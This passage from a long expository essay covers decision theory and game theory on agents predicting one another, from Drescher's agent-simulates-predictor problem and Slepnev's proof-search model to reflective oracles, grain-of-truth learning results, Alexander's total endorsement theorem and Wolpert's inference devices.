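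But no known method lets an ordinary computer factor such a number in a realistic time. With limited computing time, B would presumably need hundreds of extra bits to produce A's code, while A would still need almost none to produce B's. A could then reconstruct B, but B could not reconstruct A, even though neither has a greater description length.

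## Agents with more computing power than their predictor

Scriven's avoider used its computing power to escape prediction. In April 2010 the computer scientist Gary Drescher described an agent that isn't trying to escape prediction but loses $999,000 because it has enough computing power to simulate its predictor. He based the problem, called "agent simulates predictor", on versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Wei Dai and others had already discussed.

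### Drescher's problem

The agent faces Newcomb's problem. The predictor has too little computing power to run the agent in detail, so it relies on a high-level understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power the agent has. The agent can run the predictor from start to finish before choosing.

Drescher's agent uses Dai's updateless decision theory. For each possible action, it calculates the payoff that would follow if its own program returned that action, then returns the action with the best payoff. When the predictor runs the agent's program, this favours taking one box, because a program that returned "one" would produce a different prediction from a program that returned "both".

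In Drescher's problem, the agent first computes the prediction and becomes certain of the result, whatever it is. Its probability stays at 1 whichever action the agent supposes it will take, so the contents of the second box no longer seem to depend on the choice. Taking both boxes therefore looks $1,000 better, and the agent takes both.

The predictor can follow this reasoning too. It doesn't need to know what the agent's simulation will show, because the agent takes both boxes either way. The predictor therefore leaves the second box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. Both predictions are correct, since the predictor expected the agent to take both boxes and the agent computed that it would expect this. A program that took one box without calculating anything would have received $1,000,000.

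### Slepnev's model

In 2011, Vladimir Slepnev, who first showed that two FairBots cooperate, wrote the problem as two programs that search for proofs. The agent checks proofs up to M characters long, and the predictor checks proofs up to N characters long.

```
def agent():
    search all proofs of up to M characters
    return the action with the highest proven payoff

def predictor():
    search all proofs of up to N characters
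    if one proves that agent() takes one box:
        fill the second box
    otherwise:
        leave it empty
```

M is large enough for a proof of M characters to contain a complete record of the predictor's search. If the proof language has 100 symbols, the search covers about 100ᴺ strings, so M has to be exponentially larger than N. The predictor has less computing power than the agent, but it has an extra axiom, which states that the agent's proof system is consistent. With this axiom, the predictor can reason as follows.

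1. The agent will find a proof that the second box contains X dollars, where X is either 0 or 1,000,000, because it has room to write out the predictor's whole search.
2. The agent will therefore also prove "if I take one box, I get X" and "if I take both, I get X + 1,000".
3. Suppose that the agent nevertheless takes one box. It must then have found another proof, that one box pays more than X + 1,000.
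4. But the agent's system can also prove that the agent takes one box, by tracing its run. The system would then prove that the payoff is X and that it is more than X + 1,000, which is a contradiction.
5. The extra axiom rules this out, so the agent takes both boxes.

This argument includes M but not the steps of the agent's search, so it fits within N characters if N is reasonably large. The predictor leaves the second box empty, and X is 0. The agent proves that taking one box pays nothing and taking both pays $1,000, so it takes both.

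Everything the agent proves is true. In the logic it uses, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Since the agent doesn't take one box, "if I take one box, I get nothing" is true, and so is "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000". The agent finds a proof of the first statement by running the predictor. It can't find a proof of the second, because it would then take one box and its proof system would be inconsistent. It would help the agent to know that the second box would have been full if its designer had submitted a different program, one that takes one box, but the agent's search doesn't cover that fact.

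Some people defend the agent's choice because it can't prove from its axioms that the predictor's system is consistent, so it can't prove that the prediction would have been correct if it had taken one box. This may excuse an agent that can't change its axioms, but a designer who knew about the predictor would still submit a different program.

### Who is larger?

Like the bounded FairBot with the smaller budget, Slepnev's predictor knows what an agent with a far larger budget will do. The predictor has stronger axioms than the agent, so a defender of the complexity comparison could call it the larger of the two. But the agent also knows what the predictor will do, because it runs the predictor. The smaller party therefore knows the larger one's action whether size is measured by budget or by strength of axioms.

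*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* describes the general pattern as one side having stronger axioms and the other having stronger powers of deduction. It credits Jessica Taylor with the idea for a version in which both sides have more power than any computer. One side has an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that can always tell whether a program stops, and the other has an oracle one level higher.

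The agent loses money because it acts on what it knows. If it ran the whole simulation and then took only the second box regardless of the result, a predictor that could read this rule in its code would fill that box. The agent would know as much as before and would get $1,000,000.

### An agent that trusts the predictor

A 2015 formulation gives the agent and the predictor standard proof systems. One uses PA and can search all its proofs. The other uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, but can search only proofs up to a fixed length. ZFC is stronger than PA and can prove that everything PA proves is true. If the agent has PA and the predictor has ZFC, the agent takes both boxes, as in Slepnev's model. If they swap systems and search limits, the agent does much better.

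| | Predictor | Agent | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent simulates predictor | ZFC, limited search | PA, unlimited search | $1,000 |
| Agent trusts predictor | PA, unlimited search | ZFC, limited search | $1,000,000 |

In the second case, the agent first looks for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, and so on in descending order. It takes the action named in the first proof it finds.

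1. The agent's run has a limited number of steps, so PA can prove which action it takes by writing out the run.
2. ZFC knows this, and also knows that PA proves only truths. It therefore has a short proof that the agent takes one box exactly if PA proves that it does.
3. The predictor fills the second box if it finds such a proof in PA. So the agent can prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000.
4. The agent can't prove that taking both pays $1,001,000. If it did, it would take both, the predictor would find a proof of this and leave the second box empty, and the payoff would be $1,000. ZFC would then contradict itself.

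The agent therefore takes one box for a good reason, namely that its choice and the prediction go together.

This solution assumes that ZFC is consistent, that the agent's axioms imply that the predictor's are reliable, and that the predictor can trace the agent's run. The last assumption removes what made Drescher's problem hard, because it gives the predictor more deductive power than the agent. Even in a finite version, the predictor may need far more power than the agent, because a trace of 1,000 steps can require 1,000 descriptions of the agent's memory, each up to about 1,000 symbols long, or up to about a million symbols in all.

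Two consistent systems at least as strong as PA can't each prove that the other is consistent. If they did, the first could prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem such a system can do only if it is inconsistent. In Slepnev's model, the predictor's system already has an axiom that the agent's system is consistent, so we can't help the agent by simply adding an axiom that the predictor's system is consistent.

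### A predictor that stops waiting

Slepnev also worked on a simpler predictor, for which Dai deserves much of the credit. It runs the agent for N steps and, if the agent hasn't finished by then, assumes that it will take both boxes. A one-line program that takes one box earns $1,000,000 immediately. It is harder to write a general-purpose agent that works out for itself, within N steps, that it should take one box.

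An agent that searches for proofs in order of length usually fails. Suppose the predictor waits N steps for the agent, where N is about 10¹⁵ and has no pattern, so writing it down takes about 50 bits. A proof about the predictor has to quote its code, which contains N, so the proof is longer than 50 bits. The agent must go through more than 2⁵⁰ strings (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵) before reaching that proof, and by then the predictor has stopped waiting. A longer wait doesn't help, because doubling N makes it one bit longer to write down, which doubles the search.

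The agent can succeed if N is enormous but easy to write down, such as 10^(10^(10^10)). The proof it needs is then short, and the search ends long before step N. Slepnev's agent for this case can calculate an upper limit on its own running time, so it can prove that the predictor will see it finish.

Here the predictor's success depends on the description length of its own time limit. If the limit has no pattern, the predictor never sees this agent reach a decision, even when the limit is very long. This obstacle comes from the order in which the agent searches through proofs, so a designer could remove it by putting the right proof near the beginning, as with the bounded FairBots.

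### Can a weaker predictor be right?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, and Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, disagreed online about whether Drescher's problem makes sense. They started from a version with many rounds, in which an agent can learn that the second box tends to be full after it has taken one box. Kosoy pointed out that an agent who cares little about later rounds will still take both boxes in the first round, and thought this was right given what the agent cares about.

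Demski replied that impatience doesn't explain the loss. Suppose the agent and the predictor both have time to think before the first round. The predictor is much slower, but it has the agent's code and has learned from similar cases how such agents behave. An agent disposed to take one box would then earn more even in the first round. And if the agent expects no further problems like this one, later rewards give it no reason to take one box.

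Kosoy doubted that anyone could describe such a case consistently. If the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, it can work out the prediction and do the opposite, like Scriven's avoider with the larger budget. So we can't assume both that the agent is much stronger and that the predictor is likely to be right. She also asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right in the first round. It would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors in turn, and would then also learn that taking one box leads to a full box.

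Demski agreed that the agent could make itself unpredictable, but said that it had no particular reason to, so the predictor had no reason to expect it to do so. The payoffs support his view when the predictor fills the second box only after proving that the agent will take that box alone. A sound predictor can't prove this about an agent that does the opposite of every prediction, so it leaves the box empty. The agent sees that the predictor expects it to take both boxes, so it takes only the empty one and gets nothing. Scriven's avoider needed an additional reward for surprising the predictor, and Newcomb's problem doesn't offer one.

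Kosoy's objection therefore applies, like Scriven's argument, only to agents that resist prediction.

#### Deciding early

Demski's main suggestion was that the agent should decide early. If it calculates until the end before choosing, a slower predictor may be unable to follow it. But if it settles on one box near the beginning, the predictor has time to see this, and the agent can spend the rest of its time thinking about other things.

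The agent could learn that deciding early is a good idea by spending the first part of its time practising on smaller problems of the same kind. While trying to do as well as possible in each, it could notice that being predictable helps in some of them. Demski admitted that it might notice too late, and then it could do no better than take both boxes. He also agreed with Kosoy about predictors whose first guess is fixed or random, because no early decision can influence that guess.

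Another version of this idea uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. The agent chooses its policy using the inductor's early probabilities. At that stage the inductor hasn't yet computed the prediction, but it may have learned that such predictors are usually right, even if they use a stronger logic than its own.

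An agent that decides early can still run the predictor later. If it could also win a prize for reporting the prediction correctly, it could choose its box first and then run the simulation in a separate part of its program that can't change the choice.

#### Kosoy's construction

Kosoy thought deciding early sounded fairly reasonable, and showed how a learning agent could come to do something similar. Her agent repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a predictor that copies the move it expects the agent to make, which makes the game much like Newcomb's problem.

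1. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's current state. It already knows the rest of the agent's code, and if the agent randomizes, it sees the random bits too.
2. It tries to simulate the agent's next move. This works as long as the agent runs no program in that round that is too expensive for the predictor.
3. If the simulation succeeds, the predictor plays the move that it expects from the agent. If not, it might, for example, defect.
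4. Over many rounds, the agent can learn that the predictor cooperates whenever the agent cooperates and avoids expensive programs.

With the payoffs used earlier, this rule guarantees the agent 2 per round. If nobody can exploit the predictor, the agent can't do better, so it ends up cooperating and not running its computationally heavy programs. Kosoy has to assume that the agent considers from the start that running a program might affect the rest of the world, because an agent that dismissed that possibility could never learn the rule.

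She also considered an agent that can observe its own state. This agent can learn the predictor's whole policy, meaning exactly how the predictor responds to every state. But that knowledge alone guarantees only 1 per round, the payoff when both defect, because the agent still doesn't know which state it will be in. The rule about programs that need little computation is much less detailed but guarantees 2 per round.

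The construction answers Kosoy's question about how the agent knows that the predictor is reliable, because the agent learns this by playing. But the agent needs many rounds to learn, so the construction doesn't cover the single-round case that interested Demski.

### Logical time

Under Demski's suggestion, a decision is early or late depending on how much thinking comes before it. He and Scott Garrabrant call this ordering logical time. The term came up in a conversation among several people, and Demski isn't sure who used it first.

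Garrabrant pictures facts as points in a network, with arrows from each fact to those that depend on it. If a path leads from a fact to an agent's decision, the fact is in the agent's past and the agent can observe it. If a path leads from the decision to the fact, the fact is in the agent's future and the agent controls it. If there is no path either way, the agent neither observes nor controls the fact. This order in logical time can differ from the order on a clock. A predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the boxes before the agent chooses, but if the prediction depends on the agent's decision, the prediction comes after the decision in logical time.

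In Demski's example, a chess player imagines moving a bishop, sees that this loses in a few moves, and leaves the bishop where it is. The real game comes after the imagined one in logical time, because the player's decision in the real game depends on the imagined loss.

An agent that predicts a decision is trying to come after it in this order. Two agents who try to predict each other are therefore competing to be later, which isn't always an advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver may win by deciding first, if his opponent can see that he is committed to going straight. Drescher's agent would likewise gain by choosing before it has worked out the prediction.

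One way to make the order more concrete is to sort statements by the length of their proofs, so that an agent that can search through longer proofs comes later. In Slepnev's model this places the agent after the predictor, which is why the agent treats the prediction as settled. But the predictor's extra axiom gives it a short proof of what the agent will do, which also places the predictor after the agent, creating a loop. Demski explains that the order in such cases has two dimensions, length of proof and strength of logic. The agent can't recognise the loop because, under its weaker logic, it treats the prediction as something it cannot influence.

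For logical inductors, the two dimensions roughly merge, since an inductor with more time learns to predict what stronger logics will prove. An inductor with little time can still forecast an agent that thinks for much longer, if such agents eventually settle into a reliable pattern. Demski adds that any method other than running the agent could be wrong, even a proof from stronger axioms, because those axioms could be inconsistent.

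In a familiar problem about a hitchhiker, a man stranded in a desert promises to pay a driver for a lift once they reach town, and the driver has to judge from his face whether he will. The driver can't simulate the man's brain, but has seen how other people's expressions relate to what they do later. This can be enough to predict his choice, even though the man has the whole journey to think about whether to pay.

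Demski regards logical time as an aid to intuition and doesn't want anyone to formalize it. The idea still corrects the complexity comparison in one respect. An agent doesn't have a single place in logical time, because it can make one decision after a thousand steps and another after a billion. Its computing budget sets only the latest point at which it could decide.

### The computation behind the choice

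Even the number of steps that an agent takes before it chooses can mislead. Slepnev's agent runs an enormous search, and the predictor still knows the outcome. Consider five agents that can all compute far more than their predictor, which fills the second box only if it can prove that the agent will take one box:

| What the agent does | Does the choice depend on a long computation? | Can the predictor know the choice? | Payoff |
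|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box immediately | No | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| Computes the prediction, then takes one box regardless | No | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| Computes the prediction, then takes both regardless | No | Yes | $1,000 |
| Computes the prediction, then does the opposite | Yes | No | $0 |
| Lets the last bit of HashBot's loop decide | Yes | No, if the hash has no shortcut | $0 or $1,000 |

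Comparing budgets does not distinguish the five agents. The second agent also does as much computing as the fourth, but the predictor can ignore that computing, as it can with the version of HashBot that throws away its result. The predictor therefore needs to keep up only with the computation that B uses to decide, however much more B could do. But because of Rice's theorem, no general method can identify that computation in every program.

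## Agents that predict each other, 1993 to 2025

Slepnev's agent and predictor know each other's moves, and so do two FairBots. Both cases would be impossible if an agent had to be more complex than another to know it. But these programs are given each other's code, and none of them gains by being unpredictable. Mutual knowledge is harder to explain when agents must learn each other's strategies by playing, or when one of them benefits from surprising the other.

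### Learning from play

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players in a game that repeats forever. Each player knows its own payoffs and assigns a probability to each strategy an opponent might use. It updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule as it sees more moves, and plays a best reply to them.

Such players eventually predict each other accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The theorem requires each player to start by assigning a probability above zero to the strategy its opponent actually uses, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth.

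The grain of truth can be very small. If the opponent doesn't choose at random, the limit on mistakes for weighted majority applies. A player that gives the true strategy a probability of 1/1,000 and always predicts the more probable move makes at most nine mistakes. Each mistake at least halves the total probability that remains, so ten would leave at most 1/1,024, which is less than the 1/1,000 the true strategy keeps.

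The condition does not involve size, so two equally complex players can learn about each other. But they learn only about situations that come up. Two players who cooperate in every round learn to expect cooperation and may never find out how the other would respond to a defection, so each can predict the other's actions without knowing its whole policy.

### Best replies outside the list

The condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy depends on its beliefs, and each player has to consider the strategy that is a best reply to the other player's beliefs.

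Kalai and Lehrer gave a simple example in which this works. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players consider only strategies that cooperate until a certain round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. These include one that never defects first. The best reply is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever. This reply is also one of the strategies the players consider.

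*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that the example fails if tit-for-tat is added to the list. Suppose a player defects first, and the opponent defects in the next round. If the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, cooperating once would lower the player's payoff by 1 in that round but restore cooperation, which would raise it by 1 in every later round. A patient player may want to try this, but no strategy on the list cooperates again while the opponent is still defecting.

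We could add the new strategy, but some best reply to the longer list might then be missing from it. Leike and colleagues consider this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. If that were always true, two Bayesian agents could never have a grain of truth about each other.

A player also can't consider every strategy, because there are uncountably many and it can't give each a positive probability. It could give one to every computable strategy, but Legg's contrary agent shows that no program can learn to predict all of those. A Bayesian reasoner that did learn to predict them all would not be computable, so its own strategy would generally not be among those it considers.

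Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by considering all the programs that might produce it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) explain in *Reflective Oracles* that it is uncomputable because some programs write a few bits and then run forever without writing more. Solomonoff induction can learn to predict any program, but this doesn't guarantee that it can predict a copy of itself.

### Two impossibility results

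Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, discuss two theorems that seem to rule out an interesting grain of truth. John Nachbar published the earlier one in 1997. It covers repeated games such as matching pennies, and shows that no class of strategies can have all of these properties:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
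- The class stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the moves.
- For every randomized strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that always makes a move to which the randomized one gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a reply in the class that is close to the best.

In matching pennies, the matcher wins when the coins match, and the mismatcher wins when they differ. Suppose the matcher's best reply to its beliefs is a deterministic rule. The mismatcher, who is Scriven's avoider again, can win every round by following the same rule with heads and tails swapped. A matcher who learned to predict this strategy would stop losing to it, so the original rule would not have been a best reply.

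Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved the other theorem in 2001. They changed each player's payoffs by small random amounts and showed that in some games the players then almost never learn to predict each other. In matching pennies, a rational player chooses at random only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. Suppose the matcher gets 1.003 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. Heads and tails are then worth the same to the matcher only if the mismatcher plays heads with probability 1/2.003, or about 0.49925. A mismatcher who doesn't know the exact payoff would choose that probability only by luck.

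If the players don't choose at random, each could exploit the other as soon as it learned to predict the other's choices. So they either fail to predict each other or fail to act on what they have learned.

### Predictions that may be random

Fallenstein and colleagues consider matching pennies between two programs that have unlimited computing power and each other's source code. If both are deterministic, they can't both predict the other's move correctly and respond to it. If the matcher plays heads, the mismatcher foresees this and plays tails, but the matcher foresees that and plays tails too. If each runs the other's program to predict its move, neither ever finishes. Binmore had concluded in 1987 that a machine can't predict its opponents perfectly and play the game at the same time.

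A device that can tell whether any ordinary program halts would not solve the problem. A program with such a device could predict ordinary programs, but in general it couldn't predict another program that has the device.

Fallenstein and colleagues instead give both players access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the same oracle. Each question specifies a program M that returns 0 or 1, and a probability p. The oracle returns 1 if the probability that M returns 1 is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer or choose at random.

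This last rule lets the oracle deal with a program that asks about itself and does the opposite:

```
def liar():
    return 1 - oracle(liar, 0.5)
```

The program returns the opposite of the oracle's answer, so an oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead returns 0 and 1 with equal probability, the program returns 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, and a random answer is correct.

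To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues start with any set of probabilities for the oracle's answers. These determine how every program behaves, which in turn determines which answers would be correct. A fixed-point theorem shows that for at least one set of probabilities, the oracle's answers are already correct.

In matching pennies, let q be the probability that the mismatcher plays heads and s the probability that the matcher does. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.

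1. Heads is worth q to the matcher and tails is worth 1 − q. The matcher therefore asks the oracle whether q is above 0.5, and plays heads if the answer is 1.
2. Heads is worth 1 − s to the mismatcher and tails is worth s. The mismatcher therefore asks whether 1 − s is above 0.5, and plays heads if the answer is 1.
3. If q were above 0.5, the matcher would always play heads. The mismatcher would then always play tails, so q would be 0. A value of q below 0.5 leads to a similar contradiction.
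4. So q is 0.5. If s were anything else, the mismatcher would always play the same side, so s is 0.5 too.

Both players therefore choose at random, using randomness from the oracle. Each can find the other's probability by asking the oracle whether it is above one half, then above one quarter or three quarters, and so on. After 20 questions, a player knows the probability to within about one in a million but still predicts individual moves correctly only half the time. By the object test, it knows the other player's policy but not its action.

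Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of the game results from some reflective oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other and each must choose a side of the road. The same code can lead both to drive on the left or both to drive on the right, depending on the oracle. So the drivers' knowledge of each other depends on the oracle they share as well as on their code.

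### Players of equal power

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to find a large class of strategies with a grain of truth. The class contains every strategy that a program can compute with access to a particular reflective oracle, so it includes all ordinary computable strategies. They had to show that it also contains a Bayesian reasoner's predictions about the class and a best reply to those predictions.

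The reasoner's predictions used to fall outside the class because some programs never return an answer. The oracle fixes this by filling in the missing probability. Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle treats it as returning 1 with some probability between 0.3 and 0.5. The reasoner can then combine the predictions of all programs without finding out which ones stop.

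To find its best reply, the agent asks the oracle which move is worth more, as the players did in matching pennies. If two moves are worth the same, the oracle may choose between them at random.

Every Bayesian agent of this kind therefore gives positive probability to the strategies of other equally powerful agents, so a Bayesian need not be more powerful than whatever it learns to predict.

Wyeth and colleagues explain that the impossibility theorems don't apply because the class lacks the third of Nachbar's properties. The class contains a strategy that, in round t, uses the oracle to find out what program number t would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class has some number t, so this opposing strategy never makes the same move as it in round t. A deterministic best reply always exists, but it is usually outside the class.

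Foster and Young's argument fails because the players can't have arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. The class is countable, and the oracle can fill in the missing probabilities so that heads and tails are worth exactly the same. Avoiding Foster and Young's result this way requires the oracle, and the result still holds for the random payoffs they considered.

No program can answer every question as a reflective oracle would, but Leike and colleagues found a reflective oracle that a program can approximate. At stage k, the program proposes answers to the first k questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps to check whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it moves to the next stage. If it can't extend its earlier answers consistently, it goes back and tries others. The answers eventually settle, but nobody can tell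 in general when they have. An agent that must move within an hour can use the program's current guess, but can't be sure the guess is close to the final answer.

### When the players don't know the game

In Kalai and Lehrer's games, players know their own payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues proved that Bayesian players who use the new class converge in such games, which the 2016 paper had claimed without a full proof. They also corrected that paper's claim that each player must know that the others are Bayesian.

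If the players also have to learn the game, even a grain of truth may not be enough. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players don't know that they are playing matching pennies. The matcher keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the mismatcher always plays heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds.

Both players could do better. The matcher could win every round by always playing heads, and the mismatcher could win two thirds of them by always playing tails. But each believes that if it changed its strategy, it would very probably win nothing from then on, so neither tries. Both have a grain of truth and learn to predict what they will win with their current strategies, but this gives them no reason to change.

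Thompson sampling solves this problem by making the players explore. A player draws one hypothesis about its surroundings at random, according to the probabilities it currently assigns. It acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then updates the probabilities and draws again.

If all players do this with the class based on a reflective oracle, then in any computable game the probability that a given player plays close to a best reply approaches 1. The players needn't know at the start that other players exist, because each treats the others as part of its environment.

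The agents must still all use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for real agents. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture. The assumption matters because agents with different oracles could expect different equilibria, like a driver who expects everyone to keep left meeting one who expects everyone to keep right.

### Agents with limited computing time

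The theory of bounded rational inductive agents, published in 2023, doesn't use an oracle. Its agents face decision problems repeatedly and don't need to work out everything that follows from what they know. Each hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an action and predicts the reward for taking it. An agent must keep testing every such hypothesis and follow those whose advice yields the high rewards they predict.

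Such an agent learns to value a bet at its average payoff if it can't find a pattern in the results. Suppose a ticket pays $1 whenever RoundBot cooperates. RoundBot's code determines its moves, but an agent that can't finish the hashes in time should learn to value the ticket at about 50 cents, as if RoundBot tossed a coin. The agent knows how often RoundBot cooperates without knowing its next move.

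When these agents play each other, they can converge to many different outcomes, according to a theorem that resembles Tennenholtz's for program games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these outcomes include both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. So learning about each other doesn't by itself determine what the agents will do.

### Knowing that another agent is always right

None of these results requires one agent to exceed the other. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, defined a stronger kind of knowledge and proved that this kind does require it. Each of his agents lists true statements forever, following a procedure that a computer could carry out, and knows everything that follows from what it knows. The agents don't play games or observe anything.

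He measures these agents with ordinals, which extend the whole numbers with infinite ones. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after every whole number and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Any decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

Programs can serve as names for ordinals. A program that prints nothing names 0. A program that prints only names of ordinals names the smallest ordinal greater than all those ordinals. So a program that prints only a name for 0 names 1, and one that prints only names for the finite numbers, covering all of them, names ω.

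An agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which the agent knows a name and knows that it is a name. If an agent recognises names for all the finite numbers and no other ordinals, its level is ω.

In Alexander's terms, A totally endorses B if it meets two conditions. A must know that whatever B knows is true. And for every property that the language can express, A must know a program that lists exactly the numbers that B knows to have that property. Alexander proved that A's level is then strictly higher than B's:

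1. A knows a program P that lists exactly the names of ordinals that B recognises.
2. A knows that B is always right, so A knows that everything P lists really is the name of an ordinal.
3. A knows the rule that a program which lists only names of ordinals is itself such a name. So A knows that P names an ordinal.
4. P names the smallest ordinal above all those that B recognises, which is B's level. A's level must be above every ordinal for which it recognises a name, so it is higher than B's.

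For example, if B recognises names only for the finite numbers, P names ω, and A's level is at least ω + 1.

Two agents therefore can't totally endorse each other, since A's level would have to be both above and below B's. An agent also can't totally endorse itself, as William Reinhardt had shown earlier. An endless chain in which each agent totally endorses the next is impossible too, because their levels would have to decrease forever.

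Total endorsement implies a higher level, but an agent can have a higher level than another without totally endorsing it. A might recognise names for far larger ordinals than B does and know nothing about B, so having a higher level isn't the same as knowing B. Symmetry of information led to a similar conclusion about description length.

Each FairBot knows that the other will cooperate, but it doesn't need to know that every statement the other could prove is true, as total endorsement would require. Alexander's theorem rules out mutual total endorsement, but not the knowledge the FairBots have of each other. The theorem also concerns what B knows rather than what B does, so by the object test it doesn't establish who can predict a move.

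Alexander applies the theorem to the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. He argues that a designer would know its creation's code and that the creation is right about mathematics, so the creation would have a lower level than the designer. But knowing the code may not be enough to establish that the machine never makes a false statement, because by Rice's theorem no general method can do this for every program. Alexander allows an exception in which two designers each write part of the machine and keep their part secret from the other.

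### Devices that answer questions about each other

In 2008, the physicist David Wolpert found a limit on mutual prediction that doesn't depend on any measure of size. He considered devices that can be set to a question and then answer yes or no. Device A infers device B if, for each of the questions "Does B answer yes?" and "Does B answer no?", A has a setting that guarantees a correct answer. If any setting of A can occur together with any setting of B, at most one of the two devices can infer the other.

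If each device could infer the other, we could set A to the question "Does B answer yes?" and B to the question "Does A answer no?". To be correct, A would have to give the same answer as B, and B would have to give a different answer from A, like the matcher and the mismatcher in matching pennies. They can't both be correct, so at most one of the devices can infer the other.

The two devices can still sometimes be right about each other. If each is set to determine whether the other answers yes, and both answer yes, both are correct. Wolpert's theorem rules out only a guarantee that both will be right for every combination of questions.

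One device can have this guarantee without being more complex than the other. If A waits for B's answer, A can copy that answer for one question and reverse it for the other, which takes almost no computation. B then can't infer A, however complex B is, because A answers later.

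## Knowledge as the ability to answer or to act

One of Wolpert's devices infers another by giving correct answers about it, even without a model of it. Computer scientists had already defined knowledge in a similar way, because a machine can act only on what it can work out.

### What an agent's own procedure can establish

Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), divide an agent's state into data and an algorithm. The data are what the agent has observed so far, such as an opponent's code. The algorithm takes the data and a statement, and returns one of three answers:

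- "Yes" means that the agent knows the statement.
- "No" means that the agent doesn't know it, which is different from knowing that it is false.
- "?" means that the agent can't work out whether it knows.

An agent has algorithmic knowledge of a statement if its algorithm outputs "Yes" for that statement. The algorithm must finish within one round, and the modeler chooses how long a round lasts.

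Suppose an opponent has HashBot's code and must work out whether HashBot cooperates. A careful algorithm can run the loop and answer if a round lasts two weeks, but it returns "?" if the round lasts an hour. Halpern and colleagues also keep the standard logical account of knowledge, which they call implicit knowledge. Under that account, the opponent with an hour knows HashBot's move implicitly, though not algorithmically. Halpern and colleagues illustrate the difference with someone who receives an encrypted message without the key.

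Two agents can also have the same data and know different things. A novice and an expert at blackjack may see the same cards, but the expert uses a better algorithm to decide whether to draw another.

Because the algorithm can be wrong, Halpern and colleagues accept that a "Yes" may express only a belief. They call an algorithm sound if it answers "Yes" only when the agent implicitly knows the statement and "No" only when it doesn't. An algorithm that always returns "?" is sound, though useless. Requiring soundness excludes the reversed model, so the criterion passes the error test.

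Conditional description length is useless for a single move because a short program can print C or D. Defining knowledge as the ability to answer raises the same difficulty, because either an algorithm that always answers "Yes" or one that always answers "No" will be right about any given yes-or-no question. Halpern and colleagues therefore count only the algorithm that is part of the agent's state.

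This doesn't exclude lucky guesses. Suppose the designer guesses that HashBot cooperates and writes an algorithm that answers "Yes" to "HashBot cooperates" and "?" to everything else. HashBot's move is the same in every possible situation, so if the guess is right, the algorithm is sound and the agent counts as knowing the move. We can avoid this by testing the agent on a family of opponents, such as 1,000 HashBots with different starting values. The designer would guess all their moves correctly with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

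### Reconstructing another agent's reasoning

Often an agent's algorithm just applies rules to what the agent has observed. In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, Pucella defines such an agent's knowledge as whatever its rules can derive from its observations.

His main example is an eavesdropper who can decrypt a message only with the right key. Suppose she intercepts an encrypted message, and then the key that decrypts it, but that key is itself encrypted with another. She implicitly knows that she has the message, but she can't derive this with her rules. Once she intercepts the key that decrypts the first key, she can use her rules to obtain the first key and then the message.

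The same method can describe how A reconstructs B's reasoning. A's rules must include:

- If B has observed something, then B knows that it has observed it.
- For each of B's own rules, such as "from s and t, infer u", a copy about B: "if B knows s and B knows t, then B knows u".

If A also knows what B has observed, A can derive that B knows each thing that B knows. For example, B may have seen that its opponent's code is a single line that returns C, and B may have a rule that such a program cooperates. A can then conclude that B knows its opponent will cooperate. A doesn't have to agree with B's conclusions, because the copied rules are only about what B knows. Alexander's total endorsement, by contrast, requires A to know that B is always right.

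To reconstruct B's reasoning in this way, A needs a copy of each of B's rules and one more rule about B's observations. If both lists are finite, A therefore has more rules than B, so the complexity comparison matters again. Two agents with finite lists cannot both reconstruct each other's reasoning, because each would need more rules than the other. Pucella allows infinite lists, which avoid this problem. The two FairBots also avoid it, because each has to prove only one fact about the other.

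The copied rules can show that B knows something, but they can't show that B doesn't know it. DUPOC had a similar difficulty proving that another program's search fails.

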